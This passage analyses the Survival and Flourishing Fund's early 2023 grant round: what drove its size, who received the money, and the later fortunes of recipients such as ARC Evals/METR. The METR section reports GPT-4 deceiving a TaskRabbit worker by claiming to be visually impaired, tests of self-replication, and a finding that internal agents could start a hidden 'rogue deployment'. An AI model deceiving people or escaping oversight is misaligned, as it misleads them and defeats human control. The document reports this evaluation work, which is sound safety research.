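The 2025 round suggests that SFF may base its estimates on what a funder has promised. In his overview for 2024, Tallinn wrote that he had pledged at least $10 million to that round. SFF estimated $10 million to $20 million, and the recommendations came to $34.33 million. If the funder usually gives more than promised, large overshoots are to be expected. The $10 million estimate for early 2023 could have been similarly cautious. That would explain why the estimate was so far off, but not why the round was twice as large as the one before it.

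### FTX or ChatGPT

Most of the remaining unexplained growth came from Tallinn's choice to give more than he had to. FTX's failure and the attention to AI after ChatGPT could each have led him to do so, but their effects are hard to separate because the two events came less than three weeks apart. SFF made its low estimate after both, so if either event doubled the round, it probably did so through something that became clear only later, such as how badly applicants needed money or how capable GPT-4 was.

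The two explanations predict somewhat different patterns of giving. A donor rescuing groups after FTX collapsed should have favored those that had lost grants, whatever they worked on, and given less as they found other donors. A donor increasingly concerned about AI should have favored AI groups and kept giving as the technology improved. Tallinn gave more in the second half of 2023 than in the first, and his yearly total rose again in 2024. This fits concern about AI a little better, but FTX's money never came back, so a donor who wanted to replace it would also have had to keep giving.

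ChatGPT is not an obvious reason for two of the grants, however. Tallinn paid $1,159,000 to ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, and $1,241,000 to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. Together they received $2.4 million, more than a tenth of the round. These grants fit better with a rescue, or with Tallinn being more generous in general.

Comparing applicants that had lost FTX money with similar ones that hadn't would be much more informative, but outsiders can't do this because SFF doesn't name the groups it turned down. If the recommenders' values for AI groups rose much more between the first and final versions than their values for other groups, that would be some evidence that GPT-4 and the debate around it mattered more than the losses from FTX.

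## Who received the money and what became of it

Seven organizations received $12.9 million of the round's $20.5 million, or 63%. None of them was new to SFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's master list shows what each had received the last time it got a grant:

| Recipient | Early 2023 | Previous SFF grant |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | $3,247,000 | $2,179,000 (late 2022, to the whole Alignment Research Center) |
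| FAR AI (two grants) | $3,091,000 | $524,000 (late 2022) |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | $1,000,000 (late 2022) |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | $1,218,000 (late 2021) |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | $343,000 (early 2022) |
| ALLFED | $1,159,000 | $427,000 (late 2022) |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | $1,274,000 (early 2022) |

FAR AI's increase was by far the largest, while Redwood Research got a little less than the year before.

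The round's total doubled partly because the typical grant grew, not only because of a few very large grants. SFF made 28 grants in late 2022 and 30 in early 2023, but the median grant rose from $198,000 to $420,000.

Almost all of the increase in funding went to groups SFF had funded before. Newcomers received $5.3 million in late 2022 and $5.7 million in early 2023, while the total for earlier grantees rose from $4.2 million to $14.9 million. Part of that rise came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and FAR AI, which counted as newcomers in late 2022 and as earlier grantees in early 2023, but the total for earlier grantees still doubled without them. If ChatGPT had inspired many promising new projects by January 2023, they received little of the extra money.

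Newcomers were still a majority of the recipients, 16 out of 29. The largest newcomer grant, $700,000, went to a team studying meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, in the laboratory of the Harvard geneticist George Church. Arkose, which tries to interest machine learning researchers in AI safety, got $683,000, and The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research outside the journal system, got $565,000. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which combines research with student programs, received $380,000. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence AI, received $300,000.

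### What kinds of work the round paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists all 30 grants as general support, so recipients could spend the money as they saw fit. The table below counts each grant in full under the recipient's main activity at the time. "Field-building" means bringing people into AI safety and giving them training or places to work and talk.

| Type of work | Recipients | Total | Share |
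|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | FAR AI (general support), Center on Long-Term Risk, Redwood Research, BERI-CHAI Collaboration, Ought, Yampolskiy's group, Basis Research Institute, Topos Institute, Center for AI Safety | $5,933,000 | 29% |
| Evaluation of AI models | ARC Evals | $3,247,000 | 16% |
| Field-building | Lightcone Infrastructure, FAR AI Labs, Arkose, PIBBSS, University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory | $4,319,000 | 21% |
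| AI governance | BERI-CLTC Collaboration, AI Objectives Institute, Centre for Long-Term Policy, Collective Intelligence Project, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Holtman Systems Research, GovAI | $2,315,000 | 11% |
| Work outside AI | Manifold Markets, ALLFED, Church Lab Meiosis Team, The Unjournal, Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, Charter Cities Institute, fp21 | $4,531,000 | 22% |
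| Unclear | Project Solve | $196,000 | 1% |

Several of these placements are debatable. FAR AI's second grant is under field-building because it was for FAR Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and only some of that work is technical. Ought, Basis and Topos do research with many uses besides safety, and the Chicago laboratory and the Centre for Long-Term Policy, a Norwegian think tank, also work on other risks. Moving the last five out of AI would lower its share of the round from 77% to 71%. Counting the consciousness institute and Project Solve as AI would instead raise it to 80%.

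By the same rule, between 23% and 38% of the late 2022 round went to work outside AI, depending on how one classifies unclear grants and general groups for rationality or effective altruism. The share in early 2023 was 22%, so SFF's shift towards AI was modest at most. The other causes received more dollars than before, whereas a donor moved mainly by ChatGPT would probably have let them shrink.

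### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes's team at ARC was a small group of employees and contractors. Paul Christiano, who led ARC, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy advised the team, according to an old home page that METR has kept online. The team wanted someone to test each powerful new AI model for catastrophic abilities before its release. If a model had such abilities, its developer would have to give strong guarantees that the model would not use them.

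The team's best-known early test was of GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of the model to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In preliminary experiments, ARC found it ineffective at this. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and the released version had improvements that the tested versions lacked. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and letting ARC do its own fine-tuning.

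In one widely reported episode, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, cites the episode in its profile of the team. It adds that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude could take even fairly basic steps towards autonomous replication.

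These tests can't be a result of the round, because OpenAI published its report more than six weeks before SFF announced the grants. But they may be one reason for the grant. The recommenders were still judging applications when GPT-4 came out, and ARC Evals then had a public example of the work it was asking them to fund. If GPT-4 influenced any grant in the round, it was most likely this one.

The grant didn't meet all of the team's needs. Giving What We Can reported that, as of July 2023, the team could use millions more dollars well over the next 18 months. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy also recommended $220,000 for the team that year. The team seems to have been trying to grow quickly rather than to survive the loss of a donor.

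In December 2023 ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit and renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). That month Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described the team's approach at greater length in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", which they defined as acquiring resources, copying oneself and adapting to new obstacles.

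METR soon had much larger supporters than SFF. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a fundraising initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. It was METR's part of a $38 million project with the research organization RAND. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, which draws on tax filings, gives METR's revenue for 2024 as $13.6 million. SFF's 2024 grant of $204,000 would be 1.5% of that. (Some of that revenue may have been for later years.)

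METR became best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also found in a randomized trial that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

In 2026 METR got much deeper access to AI companies than it had for GPT-4. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes one of the report's conclusions, that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

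METR then spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff reviewed unpublished performance data, computing use and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

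Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment discloses this and gives Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to some degree. But METR did not simply accept the company's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, while thinking that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment led many people to expect AI to be able to improve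 itself sooner.

As an evaluator, METR has good reason to seek charitable money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Barnes, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR has to compete with those companies for researchers and that its fundraising limits its hiring. At that point METR was still willing to take donations from some of the companies' employees, but it now refuses those too.

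SFF's support grew again in 2026, when the fund recommended $775,000 for METR and a matching pledge of up to $1,426,000, all from Tallinn. Even if METR collects the whole pledge, it will get about $1 million less than ARC Evals did in 2023.

### What happened to other recipients

Of the 29 recipients, 17 later appear on SFF's master list again, counting METR as the successor to ARC Evals. The seven largest had very different histories with SFF. The table leaves out matching pledges and includes Moskovitz's money in 2026:

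| Recipient | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals / METR | $3,247,000 | – | $204,000 | $120,000 | $775,000 |
| FAR AI | $3,091,000 | $464,000 | $383,000 | $200,000 | $778,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | $410,000 | $2,433,500 | $661,000 | $3,189,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | – | – | $200,000 | $362,000 |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | – | – | – | – |
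| ALLFED | $1,159,000 | – | $113,000 | $30,000 | $581,000 |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | – | – | – | – |

Lightcone was the only recipient to get more from SFF in a later year than in this round. Moskovitz contributed $3,011,000 of Lightcone's 2026 total. Lightcone evidently still needed other donors, since a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki describes its appeal for about $2 million to cover work through 2026 after institutional funders had cut back.

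ALLFED's SFF funding fell by 90% in 2024 and by almost three-quarters the year after. Most of its recovery in 2026 also came from Moskovitz. Whatever made Tallinn so generous to ALLFED in early 2023 did not last, which fits a one-off response to the FTX collapse a little better than a lasting change of priorities. (But ALLFED had received $979,000 in late 2021, so large SFF grants to it were not unheard of.)

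Ought used its nonprofit funding to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and moved it into a separate company in 2023. SFF has not funded Ought since the round, but a group has less use for grants once its main product becomes a business. Arkose has also received no later SFF grant, but that doesn't show that it closed, since Redwood and Manifold Markets haven't received one either.

PIBBSS runs fellowships that bring researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In 2023 it received its grant through a Czech charity, Epistea. By 2026 it was itself a charity, called Principles of Intelligence, and was receiving SFF grants on behalf of two other projects, Iliad and The Alignment Journal.

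The Collective Intelligence Project received another $1 million in 2024 in two equal grants from SFF's Initiative Committee, which works outside the main rounds. The Chicago laboratory received its next SFF grant, of $329,000, in 2026. Half of the 16 newcomers have received nothing more from SFF.

### Recipients that had FTX money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the round's largest recipient, had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation in 2022. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC explains that it considered the money to belong morally to FTX's customers or creditors, so it set the money aside and in 2024 returned it, less its expenses. ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought groups that had already spent their money faced a harder decision.

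SFF's grant to ARC Evals doesn't look like a replacement for the FTX grant that ARC lost. It was 2.6 times as large, and SFF had already given ARC $2.2 million in late 2022. If SFF replaced any of the FTX money, it probably did so mostly through that earlier grant.

Lightcone is a more plausible case, but the evidence is poor. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse* cites a source for a $5 million gift from FTX's foundation to the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that receives Lightcone's grants. The site also includes a claim that FTX later tried to recover $4.9 million from the two groups, but its own fact-check marks that claim as contradicted, with only 30% confidence. If these figures are even roughly right, Lightcone had lost a major donor and might also have to pay money back. The $733,000 increase over SFF's previous grant would have covered only a small part of that.

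FTX had also funded Manifold Markets, Ought and the Center for AI Safety. Of these, only Manifold's SFF grant looks like a possible replacement for FTX money, since it was more than three times what SFF had given Manifold a year earlier. SFF gave Ought $358,000, less than the $542,000 it had given in late 2021, and the Center for AI Safety's $22,000 was too small to replace any substantial funding.

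GovAI and Project Solve were less directly exposed to FTX. They received their SFF grants through Effective Ventures, a British charity that hosted many effective altruism projects and had taken $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It later agreed to repay all of it, according to crypto.news' *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation*. A spokesperson said the charity would not use donations for the settlement and that its projects could now raise money with confidence. Donors may well have worried about the FTX money in early 2023, but there is no sign that SFF gave more to compensate. The round recommended less for GovAI than GovAI had already received through its Speculation Grant.

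So the round does not appear to have mainly replaced grants that FTX had promised but not paid. FTX's collapse could still have made the recommenders more generous to all applicants, since even groups that had never received FTX money now had fewer places to apply.

### Judging the grants by later results

METR is the obvious success, and SFF's money probably let the team grow sooner than it otherwise would have, though it is hard to know what METR would have done without the grant. ARC's statement about its FTX money suggests that other donors might have funded the team. But Giving What We Can reported in July 2023 that the team could still use millions more, which suggests that other donors had not given enough. This report is better evidence because it concerns the evaluations team itself and dates from after the grant, although Giving What We Can was also inviting people to donate.

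The 2023 grant's effect on METR is hard to judge. The $17 million from The Audacious Project arrived about a year and a half later, and METR calls it its first funding on an institutional scale. The 2023 grant may have helped METR become an organization that could win such support, in which case it mattered far more than its share of METR's later budgets would suggest. Or the GPT-4 test may already have established METR's reputation, and the larger donors would have given anyway.

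The effects of smaller grants are even harder to trace. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists the US National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA, Mozilla and Chevron among its funders, so nobody could trace a particular theorem to the $69,000 that Topos received in this round. Recommenders also tended to choose groups with good reputations, which should do better than average whether or not SFF funds them.

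Failures are hard to interpret too. SFF's process favors projects that one recommender loves and others doubt, so some are likely to fail even if the recommenders choose well. A group that stops receiving SFF grants may also have found a richer donor, as METR did in 2024. Budgets from early 2023 that showed whom recipients planned to hire with and without the grant would be better evidence of its effect than anything recipients have published since.
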